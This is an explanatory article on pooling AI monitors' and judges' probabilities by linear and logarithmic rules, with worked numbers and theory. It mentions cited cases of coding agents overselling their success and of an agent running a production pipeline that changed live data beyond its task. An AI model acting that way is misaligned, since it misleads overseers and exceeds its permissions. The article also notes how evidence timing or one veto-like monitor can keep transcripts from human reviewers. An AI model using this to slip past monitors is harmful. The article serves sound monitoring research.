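# Linear and logarithmic pooling of AI monitors, judges and reward models

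## What monitors and judges report

Opinion pooling combines several probability estimates of one event into a single estimate. Statisticians developed its rules for human experts, such as weather forecasters who disagree about the chance of rain. The same problem arises in AI safety, where developers often have several AI systems check another system's output and the checkers disagree. The two standard rules are the linear pool, which averages the probabilities, and the logarithmic pool, which averages their log-odds (a rescaling of probability explained below). They can give very different answers on the same inputs. Both rules require the checkers' outputs to be numbers of the same kind, which they often are not.

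### The checkers, and why there are several

A monitor is a model or classifier that scores the likelihood or severity of a problem in an AI system's outputs or actions. It may read a single reply or a whole transcript, the record of what an AI agent did and wrote during a task. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) instructed to grade an output or compare two. A reward model gives each output a number, which developers use to train another model or to select among its outputs. The roles overlap. An LLM judge that grades transcripts for danger is also a monitor, and both judges and reward models are used in best-of-n selection, where a system generates n answers to a prompt and releases the one with the highest score.

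One reason to run several monitors is to save compute. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a safeguard in which all traffic is screened by a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activations and needs very little compute. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that needs more compute, and most exchanges never reach it.

The other reason is that models err in different directions. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had 16 language models grade 2,904 transcripts of coding agents for severity on a scale from 1 to 10. In one transcript, an agent asked to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, making changes to live data that were hard to reverse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave this a 2, Opus 4.8 a 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro a 6 and GPT-5.5 a 7. The reference grade was 8.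 Across all transcripts, averaging the grades of different models came closer to the reference than running one model repeatedly, because repetition reduces a model's noise but not its bias. Models from the same family share many errors, which limits the gain. The reference grades themselves came from a longer pipeline of language models, so the result measures agreement with that pipeline. Apollo's staff checked 100 of the pipeline's grades by hand and agreed with 99.

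### Four kinds of output

The simplest monitor output is a yes/no flag. Transluce, an AI research organisation, used flags in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, where a judge read real coding sessions and marked whether the agent had oversold its success and, if so, whether the case was severe. Flags are easy to count and act on, but whoever writes the monitor decides in advance how bad a case must be to count as a yes. Apollo Research chose a graded scale partly so that the person receiving the grades can set the alarm threshold at 7 or 4 without rebuilding anything.

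Converting a monitor's probability to a yes-or-no flag discards the degree of uncertainty. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, probabilities of 0.49 and 0.02 both become "no".

Some judges give a probability for each grade on a scale, such as severity from 1 to 5. Suppose one transcript gets probability 0.6 on grade 2 and 0.4 on grade 1, and another gets 0.6 on grade 2 and 0.4 on grade 5. A judge that prints only its most probable grade prints 2 for both. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a main source of inconsistent judge scores and recommends the mean grade instead, which is 1.6 for the first transcript and 3.2 for the second. A reader who sees only the 3.2 still cannot tell that the judge gave the worst grade a 40% chance.

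A severity grade is not a probability on another scale. A judge might give 3 out of 10 both to a trivial fault that certainly happened and to a catastrophe that probably did not.

Reward models usually return an unbounded score, positive or negative. A score of 3.2 means little on its own, because adding 5 to all of a model's scores would not change its ranking of outputs, and another reward model may spread its scores over a range ten times as wide.

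### Reading a probability from the tokens

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Before each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the prompt demands a verdict of YES or NO, those probabilities already contain a graded answer, whatever word the model then prints. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, extract it by adding up the probability on all tokens that spell YES and dividing by the total on YES and NO together:

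p(YES) = P(YES tokens) / [P(YES tokens) + P(NO tokens)]

Say a monitor is asked whether a transcript is harmful, and the next-token probabilities are 0.54 for "YES", 0.03 for "Yes", 0.38 for "NO" and 0.05 for everything else. Then p(YES) = (0.54 + 0.03)/(0.54 + 0.03 + 0.38) = 0.57/0.95 = 0.6.

In *Human-Residual Steering* (2026), each grade k that the model can give has its own token, and the model's raw output for that token is a number z_k. The probability of grade k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all grades j. For example, raw outputs of 2, 1 and 0 on a three-grade scale give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

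Gulati and Wunder had three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters judge their own answers to mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5 on a set of school problems, the token probability ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one 87% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 58% for the bare verdict. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that the mean of the distribution over grades picked the answer people preferred more accurately than the most probable grade did in 92 of 120 comparisons. They also found that writing an explanation before the grade narrows the distribution, because the grade then follows from one line of reasoning. Their judges were GPT-4o and models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the size of these effects in current models is uncertain.

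A token probability for YES is the chance that the model writes YES, and checking whether it matches how often YES is the correct answer requires data. These probabilities also cluster near 0 and 1. In Gulati and Wunder's experiments, between 68% and 96% of them were within 0.02 of 0 or 1, depending on the model and the problem set.

### Asking for a number instead

Alternatively, the model can write out its probability, as in "85% likely to be harmful", but stated numbers are coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked GPT-5 to score answers from 0 to 100 and got only about 20 distinct values, so 66.5% of comparisons between similar candidates ended in a tie. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes a hybrid that uses the token probabilities of the digits to turn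 a stated "95" into a continuous estimate.

It is not yet clear whether stated or token probabilities are more trustworthy. When GPT-5 compared pairs of answers in Landesberg's experiment, its stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.12 on average, and its token probabilities by 0.27. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) measured how far each method's agreement with human experts fell as the criteria for grading summaries became more subjective. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, agreement fell less with the token-based score. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, it fell less with stated confidence, under a prompt that warned the model about its overconfidence and had it argue both sides first. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which method does better can depend on how they are measured, even when the answers are identical, so these results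 are only tentative evidence of a trend across model generations.

Whether a team can use token probabilities often depends on the vendor. According to Hsiao, Claude models have never returned them, Google stopped offering them starting with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI offers them for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 only in some configurations. A team that wants monitors from several vendors will probably end up mixing token-based probabilities with stated ones, and a 0.9 may mean something different in each case.

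### Odds, log-odds and the base rate

A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). The odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, p/(1−p), so a probability of 0.9 gives odds of 9, or nine to one. The log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)). It is ln 9 ≈ 2.20 for a probability of 0.9, zero for 0.5, and about −2.20 for 0.1.

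When a monitor's token probabilities cluster near 0 or 1, small differences between them become large differences in log-odds. Raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.41 to its log-odds, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31. At exactly 0 or 1, the log-odds are infinite.

The base rate is the share of cases that are harmful, before considering any monitor's output. The judge in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions in a public dataset. That figure includes the judge's mistakes, but it gives a realistic order of magnitude. It corresponds to odds of 0.018/0.982 ≈ 0.0183, or about 1 to 55, and log-odds of about −4.0.

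Odds are convenient here because evidence multiplies them. If a monitor flags 80% of harmful transcripts and 2% of harmless ones, a flag is 40 times as likely on a harmful transcript. A flag therefore multiplies the odds of harm by 40, from 0.0183 to 0.73, a probability of 0.42. In log-odds, the same step is an addition, −4.0 + 3.7 = −0.3. Even after a flag from this fairly good monitor, the transcript is more likely harmless than harmful because harm was so rare to begin with.

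### Calibration and two ways to score a probability

A monitor is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a calibrated monitor gives each of 200 transcripts a 0.9 probability of being harmful, about 180 of them are harmful. If only 120 are, the monitor is overconfident at that level. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none of the reports gave calibration figures. Anyone who builds monitors on such models has to measure their calibration.

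Calibration alone does not make a monitor useful. If the base rate is 1.8%, a monitor that returns 0.018 for every transcript is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between transcripts. Scoring rules reward both calibration and discrimination by comparing each probability with the actual outcome. For the two rules here, lower scores are better.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), averaged over cases. A probability of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 on a harmful transcript and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 on a harmless one.

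The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the monitor gave to the actual outcome. A monitor that reports a 0.9 probability of harm scores −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 if the transcript is harmful and −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30 if it is harmless.

The Brier score and the log score are both proper, which means that a monitor gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Suppose the true chance of harm is q and the monitor reports p. Its expected Brier score is q(1−p)² + (1−q)p². The derivative with respect to p is 2(p−q), so the minimum is at p = q. The expected log score has its minimum at the same point. The log score penalizes extremely confident mistakes much more heavily. On a transcript that proves harmful, reports of 0.02 and 0.0001 get similar Brier scores, 0.96 and 0.9998, because no Brier score can exceed 1. Their log scores are 3.9 and 9.2, and a report of exactly 0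 would get an infinite log score.

### Three monitors and one transcript

Suppose three monitors read the transcript of an agent's work, and each returns a probability that the work is harmful. Monitor A gives 0.9, monitor B gives 0.6 and monitor C gives 0.02.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| Odds | 9 | 1.5 | 0.0204 |
| Log-odds | 2.20 | 0.41 | −3.89 |
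| Brier score if harmful | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| Brier score if harmless | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.0004 |
| Log score if harmful | 0.11 | 0.51 | 3.91 |
| Log score if harmless | 2.30 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The operator sends a transcript to a human reviewer when the probability of harm exceeds a threshold, say 0.5. A and B give probabilities above the threshold, while C gives 0.02. C may have detected something that A and B missed, such as an early message in which the user authorised the action that later looks harmful. Or C may have missed the harmful step in a long transcript. The meaning of 0.02 also depends on the base rate. If 1.8% of transcripts are harmful, a monitor that found nothing notable either way would return about 0.02, but if half are harmful, 0.02 is strong evidence that the transcript is harmless. The operator can't tell from the three probabilities which of these situations applies,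 but still needs a single number to compare with the threshold.

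## The linear pool and the logarithmic pool defined

The linear pool is the average of the monitors' probabilities. For monitors A, B and C it is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.02)/3 ≈ 0.507, above the operator's threshold of 0.5, so the transcript goes to a human reviewer. The logarithmic pool is the average of their log-odds, converted back to a probability. The average of 2.20, 0.41 and −3.89 is −0.43, which corresponds to a probability of 0.394, below the threshold, so no reviewer sees the transcript.

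### Both rules with weights

An operator who trusts some monitors more than others can give them larger weights. Let p_i be monitor i's probability of harm and w_i its weight, with weights that are nonnegative and sum to one. The linear pool is

q = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + … + w_m p_m

For the logarithmic pool, the operator first averages the log-odds,

L = w_1 ln(p_1/(1−p_1)) + … + w_m ln(p_m/(1−p_m))

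and then converts the result to a probability, q = 1/(1 + e^(−L)). This amounts to taking the geometric mean of the odds. With equal weights, the odds of 9, 1.5 and 0.0204 multiply to 0.276. The cube root is 0.651, which is again a probability of 0.394.

If A gets half the weight and B and C a quarter each, the linear pool rises to 0.605 and the logarithmic pool to 0.557, so the transcript goes to the reviewer under both rules. Weights often come from past performance, but in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) had language models set them. Each model wagers on its own prediction, and its weight is its share of the total wagered.

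Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, trace the linear pool at least to Stone (1961). Winkler (1968), in *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions*, compared several ways of combining experts' distributions. Much of the early work on the logarithmic pool dates from the 1980s. Elkin and Pettigrew cite a 1984 paper by Genest and colleagues for its name, though the pool is also called the geometric pool or log-linear pool. Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, surveyed the field and included an annotated bibliography.

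### How far one low probability moves each pool

Suppose that A and B keep their probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 while C's varies.

| C's probability of harm | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.567 | 0.600 |
| 0.02 | 0.507 | 0.394 |
| 0.002 | 0.501 | 0.231 |
| 0.0002 | 0.500 | 0.122 |

The linear pool hardly changes after the second row. A and B together contribute (0.9 + 0.6)/3 = 0.5, so the pool can't fall below 0.5 however low C's probability is. If exactly one monitor is right, and each weight is the probability that its monitor is the right one, then the linear pool is the overall probability of harm. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues) uses this interpretation to connect the linear pool to model averaging, where a statistician is unsure which of several models is true.

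The logarithmic pool has no such floor. Once C's probability is small, each further tenfold cut lowers its log-odds by about 2.3 and the pooled log-odds by a third of that, which roughly halves the pooled odds. A single member can therefore push the pool arbitrarily close to zero, an effect known as a veto. The logarithmic pool isn't always the lower of the two, though. In the first row, where C's probability is 0.2, A's 0.9 is the most extreme of the three probabilities, and the logarithmic pool is higher than the linear pool.

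Whether a probability of 0.0002 should count for so much more than 0.02 depends on how reliable the monitor's extreme probabilities are. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, consider one expert who gives an event a 0.1% chance and another who gives it 50%. The linear pool is about 25% and the logarithmic pool about 3%. They argue that if the first expert is calibrated, 0.1% reflects very strong evidence while 50% reflects none, so the pooled probability should be close to 0.1%. This argument is good when the experts are calibrated and the event was about as likely as not beforehand. Monitors often meet neither condition. Their probabilities can be badly calibrated, as Landesberg found with GPT-5, and where harm is rare, a report of 50% is strong evidence of harm.

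Engineers who track aircraft or ships with several sensors face a similar choice. According to Koliander and colleagues, logarithmic pooling is more sensitive to missed detections, and linear pooling is more sensitive to clutter (false alarms). If C missed the harmful step in a long transcript, its 0.0002 is a missed detection.

If each monitor started from the base rate, the logarithmic pool averages the evidence the monitors found, whereas the product rule adds it in full, which is right when the evidence is independent given the truth. Each monitor's evidence is its log-odds minus the log-odds of the 1.8% base rate (−4.0), which gives 6.2 for A, 4.4 for B and 0.1 for C. The average is 3.6, and adding it to the base rate's log-odds gives −0.43 again (before rounding). On this reading C found almost no evidence either way, but its 0.02 still pulls the pool a third of the way from the average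 log-odds of A and B down to C's.

### The choice can reverse a ranking

The two pools can rank the same transcripts in different orders, so an operator can't always get the same decisions from both by using a different threshold for each.

Suppose two monitors have equal weights and a reviewer has time for one more transcript. The monitors give the first transcript 0.99 and 0.3, and both give the second 0.7.

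| | Monitors' probabilities | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| First transcript | 0.99, 0.3 | 0.645 | 0.867 |
| Second transcript | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

The reviewer reads the second transcript under the linear pool and the first under the logarithmic pool. The first transcript's probabilities, 0.99 and 0.3, are 0.29 above and 0.40 below the second's 0.7, so their average is below 0.7. In log-odds, 0.99 is 3.75 above 0.7 and 0.3 is only 1.69 below it, so the average is above 0.7. The choice of pool could also change which answer a best-of-n system selects, if it picks the one with the highest pooled probability of being correct.

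### More than two outcomes

Some monitors distribute probability over several categories, such as deliberate sabotage, honest mistake and no fault. Write p_ij for the probability that monitor i gives to category j. The linear pool averages each category separately:

q_j = Σ_i w_i p_ij

For the logarithmic pool, the operator takes the weighted geometric mean in each category, g_j = Π_i p_ij^(w_i), and divides by the sum of these means over all categories:

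q_j = g_j / Z, where Z = Σ_k g_k

Dividing by Z is needed because geometric means of probabilities generally sum to less than one. For A, B and C, the geometric mean is 0.221 for "harmful" and 0.340 for "harmless", so Z = 0.561. Dividing 0.221 by 0.561 gives 0.394, the same answer as averaging the log-odds.

An example from Neyman and Roughgarden, adapted here to monitors, shows how much the two pools' results can differ with three categories. Suppose one monitor has found strong evidence against sabotage and another has found strong evidence against an honest mistake.

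| | Sabotage | Honest mistake | No fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor | 0.0004 | 0.4998 | 0.4998 |
| Second monitor | 0.4998 | 0.0004 | 0.4998 |
| Linear pool | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.946 |

Each monitor has nearly ruled out one category, and "no fault" is the only one that neither rules out. The logarithmic answer looks much more sensible if both monitors are calibrated, but the linear answer is safer if one of them rules out categories without good reason, because it still gives sabotage a 25% probability.

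Zeros need special handling in the logarithmic pool. If one monitor gives harm a probability of exactly 0, the pooled probability is also 0. If another monitor gives it exactly 1, both geometric means are zero and the pool is undefined. Koliander and colleagues note that statisticians therefore usually define the pool only for positive probabilities. A developer can replace zeros with a small number, but the pooled probability depends on which number they choose. If C returns 0, the logarithmic pool of the three monitors is 0.19 when the developer substitutes 0.001 and 0.02 when they substitute 0.000001. The linear pool is 0.50 in both cases.

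### Two ways of being closest to the members

Each pool is also the solution to the optimization problem of finding the distribution closest, on average, to the members' distributions. The two pools correspond to different measures of closeness.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions in units of the log score. If outcomes follow p but a monitor reports q, then KL(p‖q) is how much worse its log score is, on average, than if it had reported p:

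KL(p‖q) = Σ_j p_j ln(p_j/q_j)

The divergence is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise, and its value depends on their order. It is 1.27 when the true chance of harm is 0.5 and the report is 0.02, but 0.60 when those two numbers are swapped.

The linear pool is the q that minimizes Σ_i w_i KL(p_i‖q). To see why, expand the logarithm. One part of the sum contains only the members' own probabilities and doesn't depend on q. The rest is

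−Σ_j (Σ_i w_i p_ij) ln q_j

This is the expected log score of q when outcomes follow the linear pool. Because the log score is proper, the best choice of q is the linear pool.

The logarithmic pool is the q that minimizes the same sum with the order reversed, Σ_i w_i KL(q‖p_i). Here the algebra gives

Σ_i w_i KL(q‖p_i) = Σ_j q_j ln(q_j/g_j) = KL(q‖g/Z) − ln Z

where g/Z is the logarithmic pool. Only the first term on the right depends on q, and it is zero exactly when q is the logarithmic pool. What remains is −ln Z, which for A, B and C is −ln 0.561 ≈ 0.58.

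Abbas (2009), in *A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools*, used this asymmetry to give both pools a common justification, and Luo and colleagues state the same two results for language models. The linear pool is the best report if one member is right and the operator doesn't know which. The logarithmic pool is the probability that would make the members' reports least wrong on average if it were true.

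The order of the arguments in the KL divergence also explains why the logarithmic pool is more sensitive to small probabilities. If the pooled probability q is held at 0.5 while C's report falls from 0.02 to 0.0002, the linear pool's divergence, KL(p_C‖q), rises only from 0.60 to 0.69, while the logarithmic pool's, KL(q‖p_C), rises from 1.27 to 3.57. The pooled probability that minimises the logarithmic pool's total divergence therefore moves a long way towards C's report.

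### A scoring rule behind each pool

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, found that each proper scoring rule has a corresponding pooling rule, which is the linear pool for the Brier score and the logarithmic pool for the log score.

With two outcomes, the construction starts from a monitor's stake, which is its penalty if the transcript is harmless minus its penalty if the transcript is harmful. For a monitor that reports probability p of harm, the stake under the Brier score is p² − (1−p)² = 2p − 1. Under the log score it is −ln(1−p) + ln p, which is the log-odds of p. The pooled probability has a stake equal to the weighted average of the members' stakes. Averaging 2p − 1 is the same as averaging p, so the Brier score gives the linear pool. Averaging log-odds gives the logarithmic pool. Other proper scoring rules give other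 pools, and a family of generalized means interpolates between the linear and logarithmic pools.

Suppose the operator's fallback is to pick one monitor at random, with the weights as probabilities, and report its output. The expected penalty is then the weighted average of the monitors' penalties. The matching pool's penalty is never higher than this average. The gap is the same whichever outcome occurs, because the pool and the fallback have equal stakes, so a change of outcome changes both penalties by the same amount.

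No other report can guarantee a larger improvement. Such a report would have to score better than the pool both when the transcript is harmful and when it is harmless. Someone who believed the pooled probability would then expect a better score from reporting something else, which is impossible under a proper scoring rule.

For A, B and C, the improvements over a randomly chosen monitor are:

| | If harmful | If harmless |
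|---|---|---|
| Brier score, linear pool | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| Brier score, logarithmic pool | 0.010 | 0.235 |
| Log score, linear pool | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Log score, logarithmic pool | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The 0.58 in the last row is the −ln Z from the KL calculation.

The theorem is about the worst case, so a team that uses the log score may still do better with the linear pool. The last two rows show that the linear pool has the better log score if the transcript is harmful. In this example, it has the better expected log score whenever the true chance of harm is above about 0.45. I think either pool could score better on a real dataset, whichever score the team used.

 

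The correspondence does offer a way to check that a team's choice of pool is consistent with its choice of scoring rule. Neyman and Roughgarden point out that choosing the log score means treating 0.01 and 0.001 as quite different probabilities, while choosing the Brier score means treating them as nearly the same. By the same reasoning, a team has a reason to prefer the logarithmic pool if it would act differently on a 1% and a 0.1% chance of sabotage and its monitors can tell the two apart.

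### Better than the average member, but not always the best

On the log score, both pools do at least as well as the weighted average of their members' scores. Let j be the outcome that occurs. For the linear pool,

−ln(Σ_i w_i p_ij) ≤ Σ_i w_i (−ln p_ij)

This is Jensen's inequality: because the logarithm curves downwards, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. For the logarithmic pool,

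−ln(g_j/Z) = Σ_i w_i (−ln p_ij) + ln Z

A weighted geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean with the same weights, so each g_j is at most the linear pool's probability for category j. Those probabilities sum to one, so Z is at most one. This makes ln Z zero or negative, and the pool's score is no worse than the average. If the members agree completely, ln Z is zero and the pool's score equals the average.

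These inequalities hold for every transcript, so they also hold on average over any dataset. They hold even if the monitors are uncalibrated, dependent or inaccurate. But averaging several bad scores gives a bad score, so the inequalities don't guarantee that the pooled score is accurate.

Neither pool is guaranteed to beat its best member. Suppose one monitor always gives the true outcome a probability of 0.9 and another always gives it 0.5. Their log scores, where lower is better, are 0.11 and 0.69, with an average of 0.40. With equal weights, the linear pool gives the true outcome 0.7 and scores 0.36, and the logarithmic pool gives it 0.75 and scores 0.29. Both pools beat the average but do much worse than the first monitor alone.

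A pool can score better than every member when the members fail on different cases. Suppose one monitor gives the true outcome a probability of 0.9 on half of the transcripts and 0.2 on the rest, and another does the reverse. Each has an average log score of 0.86, where lower is better. The linear pool gives the true outcome 0.55 on every transcript and scores 0.60, and the logarithmic pool gives it 0.6 and scores 0.51.

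Pooling helps most when an operator doesn't know in advance which monitor is best, which is usually the case. Kascha and Ravazzolo (2010) found in *Combining inflation density forecasts* that linear and logarithmic combinations did not always beat the best individual model but protected against choosing a bad one.

The linear pool's guarantee is stronger in one respect, because it limits how much worse the pool can score than any single member. The pool's probability for the true outcome j is at least w_k p_kj for any member k, so its log score is at most ln(1/w_k) worse than that member's. With three equally weighted monitors, its score is at most ln 3 ≈ 1.10 worse than the best monitor's on any transcript. The logarithmic pool has no such limit. If the transcript is harmful and C's probability of harm is 0.0002, the logarithmic pool scores 2.10, compared with 0.69 for the linear pool and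 0.11 for A. The logarithmic pool's score gets worse without bound as C's probability approaches zero.

Learning the weights from outcomes can narrow the gap to the best monitor. Fixed weights can give one monitor all of the weight, so a method that does nearly as well as the best fixed weights also does nearly as well as the best monitor. For bounded scores such as the Brier score, Neyman and Roughgarden showed that a simple method achieves this with the matching pool. After each outcome, the method shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. Its total shortfall against the best fixed weights over T cases grows no faster than the square root of T, so the average shortfall per case shrinks towards zero.

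The log score is unbounded, which makes weights for the logarithmic pool harder to learn. In their later paper, Neyman and Roughgarden showed that no method can give this guarantee if reports and outcomes can be arbitrary, because one confident mistake by a heavily weighted member can lose more score than all later cases can recover. If every member is calibrated, such mistakes are rare enough for learning to work, with an expected shortfall that grows no faster than √T log T. Learning still works if the members are only roughly calibrated, as long as none understates the probability of an outcome by more than a constant factor.

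## External Bayesianity: updating before or after pooling

After the monitors report on a transcript, an operator may find new evidence about it, such as a log entry showing that the agent contacted an unknown server. The operator can pool the monitors' probabilities and then update the result on the log entry, or give the entry to every monitor and pool their updated probabilities. A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if the two orders always give the same answer. The logarithmic pool has this property, unlike the linear pool.

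Albert Madansky introduced the property in a 1964 RAND Corporation memorandum, *Externally Bayesian Groups*. He proposed that a group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian, someone who revises probabilities by Bayes' rule.

### The property and its proof

Suppose the monitors distribute probability over several categories, and let l_j be the probability of the new evidence if category j is the true one. Bayes' rule multiplies each category's probability by l_j and rescales, so that monitor i's probability p_ij becomes

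l_j p_ij / r_i, where r_i = Σ_k l_k p_ik

The number r_i is the probability monitor i gave to the evidence before seeing it. A pool is externally Bayesian if, for all reports and all values of l, updating the reports and then pooling them gives the same distribution as pooling them first and then updating.

For the logarithmic pool, the weighted geometric mean of the updated reports in category j is

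Π_i (l_j p_ij / r_i)^(w_i) = l_j^(Σ_i w_i) · g_j / Π_i r_i^(w_i)

where g_j is the geometric mean of the original reports. The divisor on the right is the same for every category, so it drops out in the rescaling. If the weights sum to one, the exponent on l_j is 1, which leaves l_j g_j. Rescaling that gives the updated pool, which completes the proof. Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the logarithmic pooling approach*, give essentially the same argument. With two outcomes it is simpler still: the evidence adds the same amount to every monitor's log-odds, so it adds that amount to their weighted average.

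### Two monitors and a log entry

Suppose two equally weighted monitors give probabilities of harm of 0.9 and 0.1, and the log entry is four times as likely if the agent's work is harmful as if it is harmless. Updating on the entry multiplies any odds of harm by 4, so the first monitor's probability rises from 0.9 to 0.973 and the second's from 0.1 to 0.308.

| | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
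|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Linear pool | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Both pools start at 0.5, and updating on the entry after pooling raises them to 0.8. If the monitors update before pooling, the linear pool reaches only 0.64. The first monitor was already close to 1, so it could rise by only 0.07. The second rose by 0.21, which makes the average rise 0.14.

Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, review the reasons to care about external Bayesianity. One is an argument by Russell and colleagues that a group that violates it will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Say the log entry has probability 0.8 if the work is harmful and 0.2 if it is harmless, so the linear pool gives the entry a probability of 0.5. A bettor sells the operator two tickets. The first costs $0.80 and pays $1 if the work is harmful, with a refund if the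 entry doesn't turn up. The second costs $0.08 and pays $0.16 if the entry turns up. If it does, the monitors update, the linear pool for harm is 0.64, and the operator sells the first ticket back for $0.64. The operator loses $0.08 whether or not the entry turns up.

For a monitoring system, which nobody is likely to bet against, a more practical worry is that someone could manipulate the result by choosing when evidence is used. Stewart and Ojea Quintana take this worry from Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*. With a linear pool and an alarm threshold of 0.7, the transcript goes to a reviewer if the operator uses the log entry after pooling, but not if an engineer has already put the entry in the monitors' prompts.

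### Other rules with the property

Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that, under certain regularity conditions, the logarithmic pool with nonnegative weights summing to one is the only externally Bayesian rule. The version in Genest's 1983 thesis, *Towards a consensus of opinion*, for example, requires a rich enough space of possibilities. It also requires that, before rescaling, the pooled probability of each possibility be the same function of the members' probabilities for that possibility alone. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, described all the externally Bayesian rules and gave conditions, including having at least three possibilities, under which only the logarithmic form remains.

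Most monitors answer a yes/no question, and for such questions the median is externally Bayesian, as the logarithmic pool is. If monitors A, B and C report 0.9, 0.6 and 0.02, the median is B's 0.6. Shared evidence moves all three log-odds by the same amount, so B is still the median afterwards, and updating the reports before taking the median gives the same result as updating the median itself. The maximum is externally Bayesian for the same reason. An operator who wants the same result on a yes/no question whether updating comes before or after pooling can therefore choose a rule without a veto.

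*A theory of Bayesian groups* (Dietrich, 2019) proves that, for three or more possibilities, only logarithmic pools with weights summing to one are externally Bayesian, vary continuously with the reports, and are uniform when every report is uniform. The result assumes that everyone gives some shared possibility a positive probability, and it also covers evidence that rules some possibilities out.

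Dietrich notes that rules with variable weights can still be externally Bayesian if all probabilities and likelihoods have to be positive, as in the older papers. With two outcomes, for example, a developer could give less weight to a monitor whose log-odds are far from the others'. Shared evidence doesn't change the gaps between the monitors' log-odds, so the weights stay the same and the rule remains externally Bayesian.

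### Evidence that is itself uncertain

Bayes' rule in its simplest form treats the evidence as certain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey considered someone who sees a coat by candlelight. The coat looks blue, but the observer isn't sure, so the probabilities of the possible colours change without any reaching 1. In Jeffrey conditioning, the observer adopts new probabilities for the colours and leaves unchanged all probabilities conditional on a colour.

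*Jeffrey Conditioning and External Bayesianity* (Wagner, 2009) proves that a pool is externally Bayesian if and only if Jeffrey conditioning gives the same result before or after pooling, provided that the evidence multiplies every member's odds between the categories being updated by the same factor. If the members instead adopt the same new probabilities for those categories, the result can depend on the order under both linear and logarithmic pooling.

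Suppose one monitor gives probabilities of 0.72 to sabotage, 0.08 to an honest mistake and 0.20 to no fault, and another gives 0.02, 0.18 and 0.80. An investigator then reports a 50% chance that there was some fault, and everyone adopts that figure.

| | Sabotage | Honest mistake | No fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool, then adopt 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Adopt 50%, then logarithmic pool | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
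| Linear pool, then adopt 50% | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Adopt 50%, then linear pool | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the second row, both monitors have been updated to a 50% chance of no fault, yet the pool gives 63%. This happens because the logarithmic pool lacks the marginalization property. Merging the two kinds of fault before pooling would have given 50%. An operator who uses the logarithmic pool should therefore pass on the strength of the investigator's evidence, such as "four to one in favour of a fault", rather than the investigator's final probability.

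### Correcting for a new base rate

A change in the base rate affects the monitors like shared evidence. A calibrated monitor's odds of harm are the base-rate odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence it found. If harmful transcripts become rarer but look the same, every monitor's odds should be multiplied by the same factor, the new base-rate odds divided by the old.

Suppose a developer tuned A, B and C on a test set in which half the transcripts were harmful, but only 1.8% are harmful in deployment. The factor for correcting their odds is 0.0183/1 = 0.0183. It lowers A's probability from 0.9 to 0.142, B's from 0.6 to 0.027 and C's from 0.02 to 0.0004.

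| | Correct after pooling | Correct before pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Linear pool | 0.018 | 0.056 |

With the logarithmic pool, the operator can correct just the pooled number, even if the system never stored the separate reports. With the linear pool, correcting before pooling and correcting after pooling give results that differ by a factor of three.

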